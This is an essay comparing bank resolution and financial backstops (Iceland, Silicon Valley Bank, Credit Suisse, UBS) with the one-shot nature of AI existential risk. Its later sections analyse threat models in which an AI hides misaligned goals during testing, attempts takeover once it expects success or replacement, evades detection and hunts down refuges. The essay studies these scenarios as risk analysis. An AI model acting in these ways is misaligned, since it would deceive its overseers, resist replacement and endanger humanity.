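Resolution is most valuable when customers cannot easily move to another firm. The Basel Committee includes a measure of this in the score it gives the world's largest banks for their importance to the financial system. The score gives equal weight to size, links to other firms, complexity, activity across borders and "substitutability", meaning how easily other firms could take over a bank's services. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital.

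The committee estimates substitutability from a bank's share of certain services among the large banks it surveys. Within the category, payments and the safekeeping of investors' assets (custody) each count for a third, and securities trading and the underwriting of new shares and bonds each count for a sixth. Take a bank that holds 20% of the assets in custody, makes 10% of the payments, and has 3% of the trading and 2% of the underwriting:

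(20% + 10%) ÷ 3 + (3% + 2%) ÷ 6 = 10.8%

The committee counts in hundredths of a percentage point, so this bank would score about 1,083. But it caps the category at 500 because it found that, without a cap, a few banks dominant in payments and custody scored much higher overall than it had intended. Once a bank reaches 500, becoming harder to replace does not raise its required capital.

Market share is also an imperfect measure of how hard a bank is to replace. A bank with a large share may have rivals that could easily take its customers, and a small bank may offer something nobody else does. Because the scores are shares of a total, they would not change if every bank became equally harder to replace. The method identifies banks that matter more than others, so it could not show whether the group as a whole had a substitute.

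Clearing houses are even harder to replace. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade, buying from the seller and selling to the buyer, so that neither has to rely on the other to pay. It requires collateral from both. If one side defaults, the clearing house must still pay what it owes the other side, and it has to sell or replace the defaulter's trades.

Clearing houses worked well when Lehman failed. One of them, LCH.Clearnet, took over a portfolio of 66,000 interest-rate trades with a face value of $9 trillion. Fleming and Sarkar report that it resolved them within three weeks, using less than the collateral it held, and that other traders lost nothing. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange sold Lehman's own positions in bulk to three firms, at a loss to Lehman of more than $1.2 billion. The sale caused some dispute, but the exchange also avoided a wider default. Regulators later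 required traders to send many more derivatives through clearing houses.

The reform reduced the danger from a defaulting trader but made clearing houses more important. If a defaulter's collateral is too small, a clearing house normally uses the defaulter's contribution to a shared fund, then some of its own capital, then the other members' contributions. Smith notes that the Bank of England gained powers in 2023 for when these are not enough. It can demand more cash from the members or cancel contracts to bring the clearing house's payments and receipts back into balance. It has no such powers over banks. Demanding cash and cancelling contracts both keep the clearing house open by passing the loss to its members, many of them large banks that might be in trouble at the same time.

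### Iceland: when the banks outgrew the state

Iceland had about 320,000 people in 2008, and its three main banks, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir, had assets worth roughly ten times its annual output. The banks had funded their expansion largely by borrowing foreign currency. When lenders stopped renewing those loans after Lehman failed, the banks needed euros, pounds and dollars to repay them. Iceland's central bank could create krónur but not foreign currency, and its foreign reserves were small. Selling large amounts of new krónur to buy euros would have driven down the króna.

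On 29 September the government announced that it would buy 75% of Glitnir for €600 million. This did not reassure investors, who could see that the other two banks might soon need help too. Rating agencies downgraded the state's debt, the króna fell, and all three banks had failed by 9 October.

Three days earlier, parliament had passed an emergency law that let the financial supervisor take over the banks and ranked depositors ahead of bondholders for repayment. The supervisor moved domestic deposits and loans into new banks, so Icelanders could still use their accounts and cards. Foreign bondholders kept their claims on the old banks and lost heavily. Iceland had in effect improvised a resolution in which creditors abroad bore much of the loss.

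Landsbanki had also collected deposits online from more than 300,000 savers in Britain and the Netherlands, under the name Icesave. Iceland's deposit insurance fund was meant to hold about 1% of insured deposits, which might have covered the failure of a small bank but not of nearly the whole banking system. The British and Dutch governments repaid the savers and asked Iceland for about €4 billion. Icelandic voters twice rejected repayment terms. In 2013 the court that applies European market rules to Iceland held that the state had not broken those rules by failing to pay. Landsbanki's old assets eventually covered the claims.

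Iceland still needed foreign currency to pay for imports and support the króna. In November 2008 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it $2.1 billion, and the other Nordic countries promised $2.5 billion, which together came to about a quarter of Iceland's annual output. Output fell by about a tenth over two years, and most restrictions on moving money abroad lasted until 2017. But Iceland recovered and repaid the IMF early, in 2015. The weaker króna helped by making Icelandic fish and holidays cheaper for foreigners. Iceland could recover through exports only because other countries still had money to spend.

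### Silicon Valley Bank: an exception for uninsured depositors

Silicon Valley Bank had assets of about $209 billion at the end of 2022, less than 1% of America's annual output, so its losses did not threaten the government's finances. Its failure tested supervisors and the authorities' willingness to follow their own rules.

Supervisors had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems. In November 2021 they found faults in how the bank prepared for a shortage of cash, and in the summer of 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. They also planned to lower their rating of how it handled interest-rate risk, but the bank failed first. By then it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded in his April 2023 review that supervisors had not fully appreciated the dangers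 and had not forced the bank to act quickly enough on the problems they had identified.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion for the day after, together more than four-fifths of its deposits. The authorities closed the bank on 10 March. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so many customers could have lost money under the normal rules.

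American law usually requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The law allows an exception if the cheapest method would seriously endanger the financial system. Two-thirds of each of the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must agree that it would, as must the Treasury Secretary after consulting the President. On 12 March 2023 they used this exception to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature, a New York bank that had just failed. Shareholders and some bondholders were not protected. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans against government-backed bonds, valuing the bonds at the amount due at maturity rather than at their lower market price. These terms were more generous than Bagehot's advice about good collateral required.

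The FDIC's insurance fund held $128 billion at the end of 2022, so it could bear the loss. In November 2023 the FDIC put the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at the two banks at $16.3 billion and charged it to other banks. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, took over most of Silicon Valley Bank's loans and deposits.

The exception probably slowed the runs on other banks, although nobody can know what would have happened without it. It also weakened the incentive for large depositors to choose their banks carefully. Both effects came from a promise the authorities made after the failure, when they judged the losses they had planned for too dangerous to allow.

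### Credit Suisse: the plan the authorities did not use

A week later the Swiss authorities faced a harder choice over Credit Suisse, which had suffered years of losses and scandals. Its customers had withdrawn CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022, and they began to leave in large numbers again in March 2023. The authorities had a resolution plan and could have converted tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into shares. Instead, on Sunday 19 March, they announced that UBS, the bank's main Swiss rival, would buy it for about CHF 3 billion.

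The sale needed a lot of public support. Lending by the Swiss National Bank, the central bank, reached CHF 168 billion, more than a fifth of the country's annual output. The government guaranteed up to CHF 100 billion of central bank loans, using emergency powers because ordinary law did not provide for such a guarantee. It also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on some of Credit Suisse's assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. By August 2023 UBS had repaid the guaranteed loans and given up the guarantee against losses. Taxpayers lost nothing but had carried a substantial risk for several months.

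Losses also fell on investors in an unusual order. Credit Suisse's shareholders received the CHF 3 billion, while the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, cancelled about CHF 16 billion of bonds that would normally have ranked ahead of shares. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the cancellation was unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, defended the sale by saying that the resolution plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. This is a serious objection to bail-in for the largest banks, since it was designed to prevent such a crisis. But the authorities decided within days, in a nervous market and with a buyer available, and nobody can test what a bail-in would have done. Smith reports that the Bank of England was ready to make a Swiss bail-in legally effective in Britain. Her account is good evidence that the plan could have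 gone ahead, but weaker evidence that a government would choose it for a global bank.

According to FINMA, the crisis also showed that the plans for separating out vital Swiss services in an emergency could not by themselves keep those services running and protect international financial stability (reported in AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS*, 2026).

### Switzerland's attempt to prepare for UBS

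UBS solved the immediate problem by buying Credit Suisse, but the purchase left it as Switzerland's only big bank. Its balance sheet is about twice the size of the Swiss economy, according to Business Day's *Switzerland softens proposed UBS capital rules but keeps key demand* (2026). If UBS failed, there would be no Swiss bank of similar size to buy it.

The government has responded mainly by asking for more capital. UBS's Swiss parent company may currently fund part of the value of its foreign subsidiaries with debt. Suppose it holds capital of 60 against a subsidiary worth 100. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the other 40 of the loss must come out of capital held for other risks. Backing the subsidiary fully with capital would let the parent absorb the whole loss without weakening the rest of the bank. It would also make it easier to sell a subsidiary at a low price in an emergency.

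In April 2026 the government proposed raising the required backing from 60% to 100%, all of it in the strongest form of capital. It estimated that the whole package would raise UBS's requirement by about $20 billion, though UBS would have been about $9 billion short at the start of the year because it already held more than the rules required. UBS argued that the change would put it at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. It wanted to meet part of the requirement with the kind of bonds that FINMA had cancelled at Credit Suisse. Business Day reports that the government opposed this because it thought those bonds absorbed losses less well.

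The upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 in September for 90%, which UBS said would require about $16 billion (Anews, *Swiss upper house backs tougher capital requirements for UBS*, 2026). A committee of the lower house narrowly backed the same figure on 24 November. If the full lower house changes the text, it will go back to the upper house, and a referendum is possible (Reuters, *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*). The lower house was due to consider the text on 16 December 2026 (UA.News, *Swiss regulator approves UBS crisis plan*).

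On 25 November FINMA approved UBS's recovery plan, its first formal approval since the takeover, and judged that a bail-in of the bank was workable. Hirt (2026), in *Finanzmarktaufsicht*, reports that FINMA also wants clear legal powers to order a sale of the whole bank or to wind it down by selling it in parts, which would give the authorities more than one option in a crisis. According to AWP, FINMA thinks a successful bail-in of UBS would also require extensive state-backed loans. Taxpayers would therefore still back the bank's borrowing, even though the plan aims to spare them its losses.

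### The chain of backstops

Each of these banks had a series of possible rescuers, each further removed from the bank than the last and normally with more resources. The order in which they act varies, because central banks often lend before anyone knows whether the deposit insurer will have to pay.

| Backstop | What it supplies | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders and creditors | The money they have already invested | Their losses may spread panic, as the authorities feared in 2023 |
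| Deposit insurer | Money from other banks | Many banks may fail together, as in Iceland |
| Central bank | Loans in its own currency | The banks may need foreign currency or have lost too much to repay |
| Treasury | Taxes and borrowing | The loss may be large compared with the economy |
| Other states and the IMF | Foreign currency | They may be in the same crisis |

Covering a bank's losses can quickly push a treasury to its limit. Suppose a bank lost 10% of its assets and its home state had to cover the whole loss. In practice, shareholders and creditors would pay part of the loss, and perhaps all.

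| Bank | Assets compared with home economy | A loss of 10% of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 | Less than 1% | Less than 0.1% of a year's output |
| Credit Suisse, 2022 | About 70% | About 7% |
| UBS, 2026 | About 200% | About 20% |
| Iceland's three main banks, 2008 | About 1,000% | About 100% |

A proportional loss that is trivial for one state can ruin another. A state that rescues its banks can also get into trouble well before it runs out of money. Investors judge a state's promises much as depositors judge an insurer's. As the possible bill grows, they charge the state more to borrow, which makes the bill harder to pay. Bank failures also shrink the economy, which reduces tax revenue. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts, more than twice its annual output, hoping to calm lenders. The banks lost far more than the government expected,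 and by November 2010 Ireland itself needed a rescue programme of €85 billion, most of it from the IMF and other European states.

Ireland and Iceland could both get outside help. The IMF gets its money from its member countries and can lend about $1 trillion in total, less than 1% of the world's annual output. It could easily help Iceland, but it could not have done the same for every country at once.

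In a worldwide financial crisis, no other economy can send help. Governments can still borrow from their own citizens and repay them out of future taxes, much as they did after 2008. This works because the people, factories and farms that will produce the future income are still there. Civilizational ruin would take away those future taxpayers as well as the foreign lenders. Even if AI caused a terrible catastrophe in one country, other countries could still be able to help, as Iceland's neighbours did, if the danger did not spread to them.

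## 2002 to 2026: Whether a catastrophe would leave a successor or a second attempt

A worldwide catastrophe would leave no outside helpers like those Iceland had. Financial regulators have often learned through failure. Some philosophers have argued since 2002 that people could not learn to manage the worst catastrophes this way, because these would also leave no successor and no second attempt.

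People disagree about whether AI could cause such a catastrophe before its developers have learned enough from smaller failures, and about whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild.

### The argument against trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a harm endurable if people can recover from it or cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or irreversibly cripples their lives.

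| Who suffers | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death |
| A group or country | A recession | Genocide |
| Everyone | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential catastrophe |

He counted even major worldwide recessions as endurable, so the 2008 crisis belongs in the middle column. An existential catastrophe would cause extinction or "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. This definition covers civilizational ruin and some futures in which civilization survives but achieves far less than it could have.

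Bostrom pointed out that humanity learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by surviving many of them and changing its habits afterwards. Nobody could apply the lessons of an existential catastrophe, so people would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He doubted that existing institutions would do this well, because their members have never witnessed such a disaster and may not fear it enough. Prevention also benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it, so markets will tend to supply too little.

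The philosopher Toby Ord developed the argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He stressed that an existential catastrophe would always be unprecedented, so a government that waited for a track record would wait too long. He also compared two calculations by nuclear physicists, which show what happens when people must get something right the first time.

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they relied on calculations, which correctly showed that it would not. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists could correct this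 mistake because the world survived it, but nobody could have corrected a mistake of that size about the atmosphere.

People can learn from near misses. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly. Bostrom's argument rules out learning from the final disaster, but people may still learn enough beforehand if the smaller failures resemble it closely.

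### The first critical try

Many AI researchers work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. The best-known argument that they will get only one chance is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. He co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. He and Nate Soares made a similar case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has roughly these steps:

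1. Developers will build AI systems able to overpower humanity.
2. If such a system has the wrong goals, it will use that ability, and people will not regain control.
3. Developers therefore cannot align such a system by running it, watching it go wrong and correcting it.
4. They have to do the work on weaker systems, and the results must still hold for stronger ones.
5. Some problems will appear only in the stronger systems.
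6. Nobody can avoid the danger just by stopping at weak systems, because someone else will build a strong one.

The developers would have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He thinks an AI with the wrong goal would come into conflict with humans, because it could pursue almost any goal more effectively with more resources and no human interference. In his example of how it might win, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, which then build microscopic weapons. He also guesses that five other developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

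His standard for success is low, since he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think alignment is impossible. He suggests that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, in six months. They might write that textbook themselves over a century if they had unlimited retries.

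Good behavior by a weak AI system might be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 10, getting caught at −5, and carrying on as before at 0. If *p* is the chance that a takeover would succeed, an attempt is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is above one-third.

| Chance of success | A system that wants control | A system that does not |
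|---|---|---|
| 5% | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| 30% | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| 60% | Attempts a takeover | Behaves well |

Developers who watched both systems at 5% and 30% would see no difference. They could try to trick the first one into thinking it had a 60% chance. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares object that the developers would be training a system foolish enough to fall for the trick, and that a cleverer one facing a real opportunity might act differently.

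Tests of this kind can mislead people even when the product being tested has no goals. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. This was safe because a polluting car would not cause a catastrophe, but observing a powerful AI in ordinary use might allow one to happen.

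The example can also lead to a failed attempt that serves as a warning. Suppose the system expects its developers to replace it soon with one that has other goals, and dislikes this as much as getting caught. Waiting is now worth −5 rather than 0, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. One contributor to a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try for a reason like this. A failed attempt would give people the second chance that Yudkowsky says they lack, but the contributor adds that a later system with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation.

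Space missions offer a comparison. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the loss of Mars Observer, an $813 million American probe launched in 1992. After 330 days of flight, it lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers cannot easily reproduce eleven months in space on the ground, and they could not reach the probe to fix the valve.

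The comparison supports the claim that engineers often miss something when the real conditions are new, but not that they always do, since Viking 1 landed safely on Mars in 1976 at NASA's first attempt. NASA survived the loss of Mars Observer and flew copies of several of its instruments on another probe in 1996. Because the agency had money, a successor and a second attempt, it could accept a level of reliability that would be far too low for a system able to cause civilizational ruin.

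### How much developers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that developers would get no second chance if the critical try failed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that they can still learn something useful from experiments and failures before it. According to a passage quoted by a reader of *Irretrievability*, he also expects plenty of feedback about what works, which would let researchers use fairly traditional methods.

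Yudkowsky allows in *AGI Ruin* that researchers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, and that they might even deliberately produce a dangerous behavior early to study it. He thinks this would help only if they foresaw all the important problems and produced them in a realistic enough form. So the disagreement is largely about how many problems will turn up early and whether the early versions will resemble the later ones.

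*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues for more optimism because developers only have to get from one model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and can learn as they go. Methods that worked on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, do not have to work on GPT-5.4. The post adds that people already use AI heavily in AI research and that the sharp jump in ability Yudkowsky expected has not yet happened.

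Small steps would make learning easier if behavior also changed in small steps, but in the example above it does not. A new model might raise the chance of a successful takeover only from 30% to 35%, yet attempt one when its predecessor had behaved well. Developers would get more chances to notice a problem along the way, but they might not know which step was critical.

A critic in the same discussion objects that this approach relies on the AI doing nothing drastic before its developers have updated their defenses. Another says that Anthropic's methods for detecting misaligned models depend partly on the models being unable to hide their misalignment, and that the company's own reports show falling confidence as the models improve. This is his interpretation of the reports, and he does not show that the methods have failed. If he is right, the evidence from each new model may get weaker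 as developers need it more.

Christiano's reply is strongest for problems that appear early, such as careless use of computer systems or poor security. AI incidents in 2026 that stopped short of catastrophe gave developers real failures of this kind to study. The reply is weaker for a system that hides its goals until it can win, because it would behave well until then.

More time would help in either case. In a discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter thinks an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before superintelligence arrived. He offers no calculation, and the remaining risk could still be large if the initial risk was high, but few people would consider the reduction trivial.

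### Whether society could adapt as AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a single critical try. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organizations will not hand important decisions to an AI until it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

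This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would take its instructions too literally, because such a system would keep making obvious mistakes. It is less convincing about deception, because a deceptive system would carry out ordinary tasks as expected. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers have some advantages, since they can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the system. They concede that the value of examining a system's internal workings depends on the system's design and on how much people invest in the tools for doing so.

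"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research might show the true risk to be zero. It gives the asteroid YR4 as a comparison. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations effectively ruled that out. But the 2% estimate was a good reason to keep watching. Astronomers also had years before the possible impact, whereas AI researchers do not know how long they have. Bostrom makes a related point about the fear that the 1945 Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere. People have to act on what they know at the time, even if the danger later turns out to have been impossible.

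Narayanan and Kapoor cite businesses' slow adoption of AI as support for their view that it will not suddenly destroy large numbers of jobs. Some readers took this to mean that AI is safe, which the two later corrected in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, because they can use a new tool without waiting for a company to reorganize. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

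Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. In the early days of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites, and attackers briefly had a large advantage. Defenders then improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws, and used automated tools that found flaws far faster than any person could, all without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to give hospitals, schools and power grids similar help against attacks that use AI, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They admit that the American government has done little of this, so much of the protection they describe does not yet exist.

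The internet attacks were also survivable, like the bank failures that led to deposit insurance. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends resilience over "the false comfort of prediction or trying to prevent all harm", but Bostrom thinks reacting to an existential catastrophe is hopeless. Both could be right about different dangers. Adapting works well if society survives the first serious failure with its institutions working, but knowing in advance that it will requires some prediction.

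In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company that handles accidents badly could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, because the company "might take down civilization with it". They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys people's data on a vast scale. They propose preventing any company from gaining so much control, much as regulators worry about banks that are too big to fail.

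Narayanan and Kapoor favor spreading access to AI, partly through models that anyone can download, because more people could then use it for defense. If Yudkowsky is right, more developers would also mean more chances for someone to build an uncontrollable system. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still cautiously encourage such models and want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course would work only if the signs of danger came in time, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns that AI's effects may be gradual only at first.

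The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of researchers wrote for governments, describes sharp disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. According to the report, AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for it but were improving in relevant ways. This disagreement makes it hard to justify a policy that is safe only if one side is right, though it does not establish any particular probability.

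### Whether survivors could rebuild

A global catastrophe might leave many people alive. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies criticizes Bostrom for concentrating on total annihilation rather than the much more likely loss of a large part of humanity. But Bostrom did consider survivors of a nuclear war. He thought they might be reduced to Stone Age conditions, and he was unsure whether they would then be harder to wipe out than other animals.

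Luisa Rodriguez considered three cases in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), starting from a world population of about 8 billion.

| Deaths | Other damage | Survivors | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
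| 90% | Major damage to both | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Extensive damage to both | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, she thought power, water and food systems might collapse, and many more people might die fighting over supplies. But the remaining food would keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, which they could use to learn to farm, fish and hunt. These are her judgments, since nobody has data on such an event, but they rest on evidence about food stocks and how small populations have survived in the past.

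Extinction would require every group of survivors to die out. Suppose ten isolated groups each have an even chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten die out is ½ to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. If a single cause decides the fate of all ten, such as a long winter that ruins every harvest, the chance is 50%. Similarly, having many banks protects depositors much less if they all hold the same bad assets.

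Rodriguez's estimates concern survival, and survivors might never progress beyond farming. The history of farming gives some reason to expect recovery, because people developed it independently in several parts of the world, so it probably did not depend on one lucky accident. Industrialization gives less reason, because it began in one place and spread from there. Survivors would also find less coal and oil near the surface than their ancestors did. But they could reuse metal from ruined cities and would know that engines, vaccines and electricity were possible.

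Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) links these questions to research on earlier collapses. A society could recover its technology without recovering tolerable government, so the kind of society survivors would build matters as well as whether they could build one. Earlier collapses are limited evidence because neighboring societies usually survived and could trade with the people who remained or pass on what they knew.

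If survivors did rebuild after centuries, they would have a second attempt at civilization, and at building AI if AI had caused the collapse. They would benefit from the first failure only if they knew what had gone wrong. Investigators of Silicon Valley Bank's failure could consult its accounts and staff, while the survivors might have to rely on damaged computers and stories.

### Refuges and stored knowledge

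Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg describe three kinds of protection in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The risk of extinction is the chance that all three fail:

chance it starts × chance it then becomes global × chance it then kills everyone

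If these three chances are 10%, 20% and 5%, their product is 0.1%. Halving any of them halves the product, so it makes sense to work on whichever is cheapest to halve. People should not spend everything on prevention if nobody has yet tried the easy ways to help survivors.

One backstop that people could build in advance is a refuge, which would hold people, food and equipment somewhere a catastrophe was unlikely to reach. Islands could serve the same purpose. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2019), ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. Such countries could close their borders and already have farms, hospitals and working governments.

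Nick Beckstead was more doubtful about specially built shelters in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). A shelter makes a difference only if a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone outside it but not the people inside. Partial substitutes already exist, including submarines, military bunkers and remote communities, so a new shelter is less valuable, although it might still be worth building if it were cheap.

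Stored seeds and records could help people rebuild. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, keeps copies of seeds from collections around the world. In 2015 an agricultural research center that had lost access to its collection near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew some of its copies. Its scientists grew them in Lebanon and Morocco and sent fresh seeds back to the vault in 2017. This worked because the vault was outside the war and the scientists still had land, money and a way to get there. After a global collapse, survivors might lack all of these. Stored instructions would also help only if survivors could find, read and use them, so many simple copies in different places would probably be more useful than one perfect archive.

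A hostile AI would be a much harder test for refuges. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg distinguish dangers that are present everywhere, dangers that travel on carriers, and dangers in which someone deliberately hunts people down. A closed border can stop a virus because a virus does not look for another way in. An AI trying to kill everyone could search for refuges, and might locate them from construction records or satellite pictures.

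Refuges also work only if the danger passes. A nuclear winter might last about a decade, and an epidemic can end when it runs out of people to infect. A hostile AI with its own power supply and factories could last indefinitely, so no store of food would be large enough. An AI that could defeat the authorities' response could probably defeat the refuge too. Changing the last figure in the calculation from 5% to 100% raises the total risk from 0.1% to 2%.

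Refuges could still help if people used AI to make a pathogen, or if an AI caused a collapse and then stopped working because nobody maintained its power stations. They would help least if humanity permanently lost control to AI but most people survived, because humanity would still have plenty of people and seeds, and a few hundred more people from a shelter could not restore human control.

The table below includes collapses from which people might recover, although only a permanent one would be civilizational ruin.

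| Catastrophe | Outside backstop | Successor | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None. Refuges might prevent it but could not help afterwards | No human successor, though AI systems might continue | None |
| Collapse of civilization | No outside economy. Less damaged regions, refuges and stored seeds might help | Perhaps a society that survivors rebuild | Possible, perhaps after centuries. None if the collapse is permanent |
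| Permanent loss of control to AI | Human institutions might survive but could not overrule the AI | AI systems would hold power in place of people | None, even if people survive |

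## 2009 to 2025: Calculating how much risk of permanent loss to accept

If a catastrophe might leave nobody to recover or try again, people have to decide in advance how small its probability should be. Bank regulators face a similar decision when they set capital requirements, because more capital makes failures rarer but can make loans more expensive. Economists have tried to extend this kind of calculation to permanent losses. These calculations can answer some questions about AI, but as the loss grows, the answers depend almost entirely on assumptions that nobody can check.

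### A hundred banks or one civilization

Suppose a country has 100 banks, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in any year, and a new bank replaces each one that fails. About 50 banks will fail over a century (100 × 0.5% × 100), and the country will still have 100 banks at the end.

A civilization with the same 0.5% yearly chance of ruin as a bank has a 0.995^100, or about 61%, chance of surviving a century. Each bank has the same odds, but the banking system can replace banks that fail.

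| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A constant risk makes ruin practically certain in the end, however small it is. But people can sometimes reduce a risk over time. If the yearly chances of ruin are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

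(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

A civilization's chance of lasting indefinitely stays above zero if no single year brings certain ruin and the yearly risks add up to a finite number. For example, if the risk starts at 0.5% and shrinks by a fiftieth every year, the yearly risks add up to 25%, and the civilization has about a 78% chance of lasting indefinitely.

If the risk shrinks too slowly, ruin is still certain eventually, though it can take a very long time. Suppose the risk is 0.5% in the first year, one-half of 0.5% in the second, one-third of 0.5% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, yet the civilization has a 93% chance of surviving a million years, and its chance of ruin would not reach one-half for about 10^60 years.

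The same arithmetic applies to a series of AI models. If each of ten new models carries a 1% chance of ruin, the total risk is nearly 10%. If the first carries 1% and each later one is half as dangerous as the one before, the total stays below 2%, however many models follow. Someone who defends a 1% risk from the next model therefore also has to explain how risky later models will be.

### The Federal Reserve's "expected impact" method

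American regulators already want failure to be less likely at banks that would do more damage by failing. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) explains how it set the extra capital, or surcharge, for the eight American banks that mattered most to the financial system. ("GSIB" stands for global systemically important bank.) Its method starts from a simple formula:

expected loss = damage if the bank fails × probability that it fails

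The Federal Reserve picked a reference bank just below the level of importance at which surcharges begin. It aimed for every larger bank to pose the same expected loss to the whole financial system as the reference bank did. A bank whose failure would do twice as much damage should therefore be half as likely to fail.

To convert this into capital, the staff looked at the profits and losses of the 50 largest American banking companies from 1987 to 2014. They fitted a curve to the worst results, which showed how much rarer losses become as they get larger. On that curve, about 1.5 percentage points of extra capital halve a bank's chance of failing. The general formula is

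extra capital = 2.18 × ln(damage from this bank ÷ damage from the reference bank)

where "ln" is the natural logarithm and the result is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. On one of the Federal Reserve's two scales, JPMorgan Chase scored 857 for potential damage and the reference bank scored 100. The formula gives JPMorgan a surcharge of about 4.7%, and the Federal Reserve put the plausible range at 4.1% to 5.3%.

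Suppose regulators would accept a loss of $10 billion once in 200 years, an expected loss of $50 million a year. The table shows how rare larger losses would have to be to keep the expected loss the same. The last column applies the formula far beyond what its designers intended.

| Loss | How often regulators would accept it | Extra capital under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Once in 200 years | 0 |
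| $100 billion | Once in 2,000 years | 5% |
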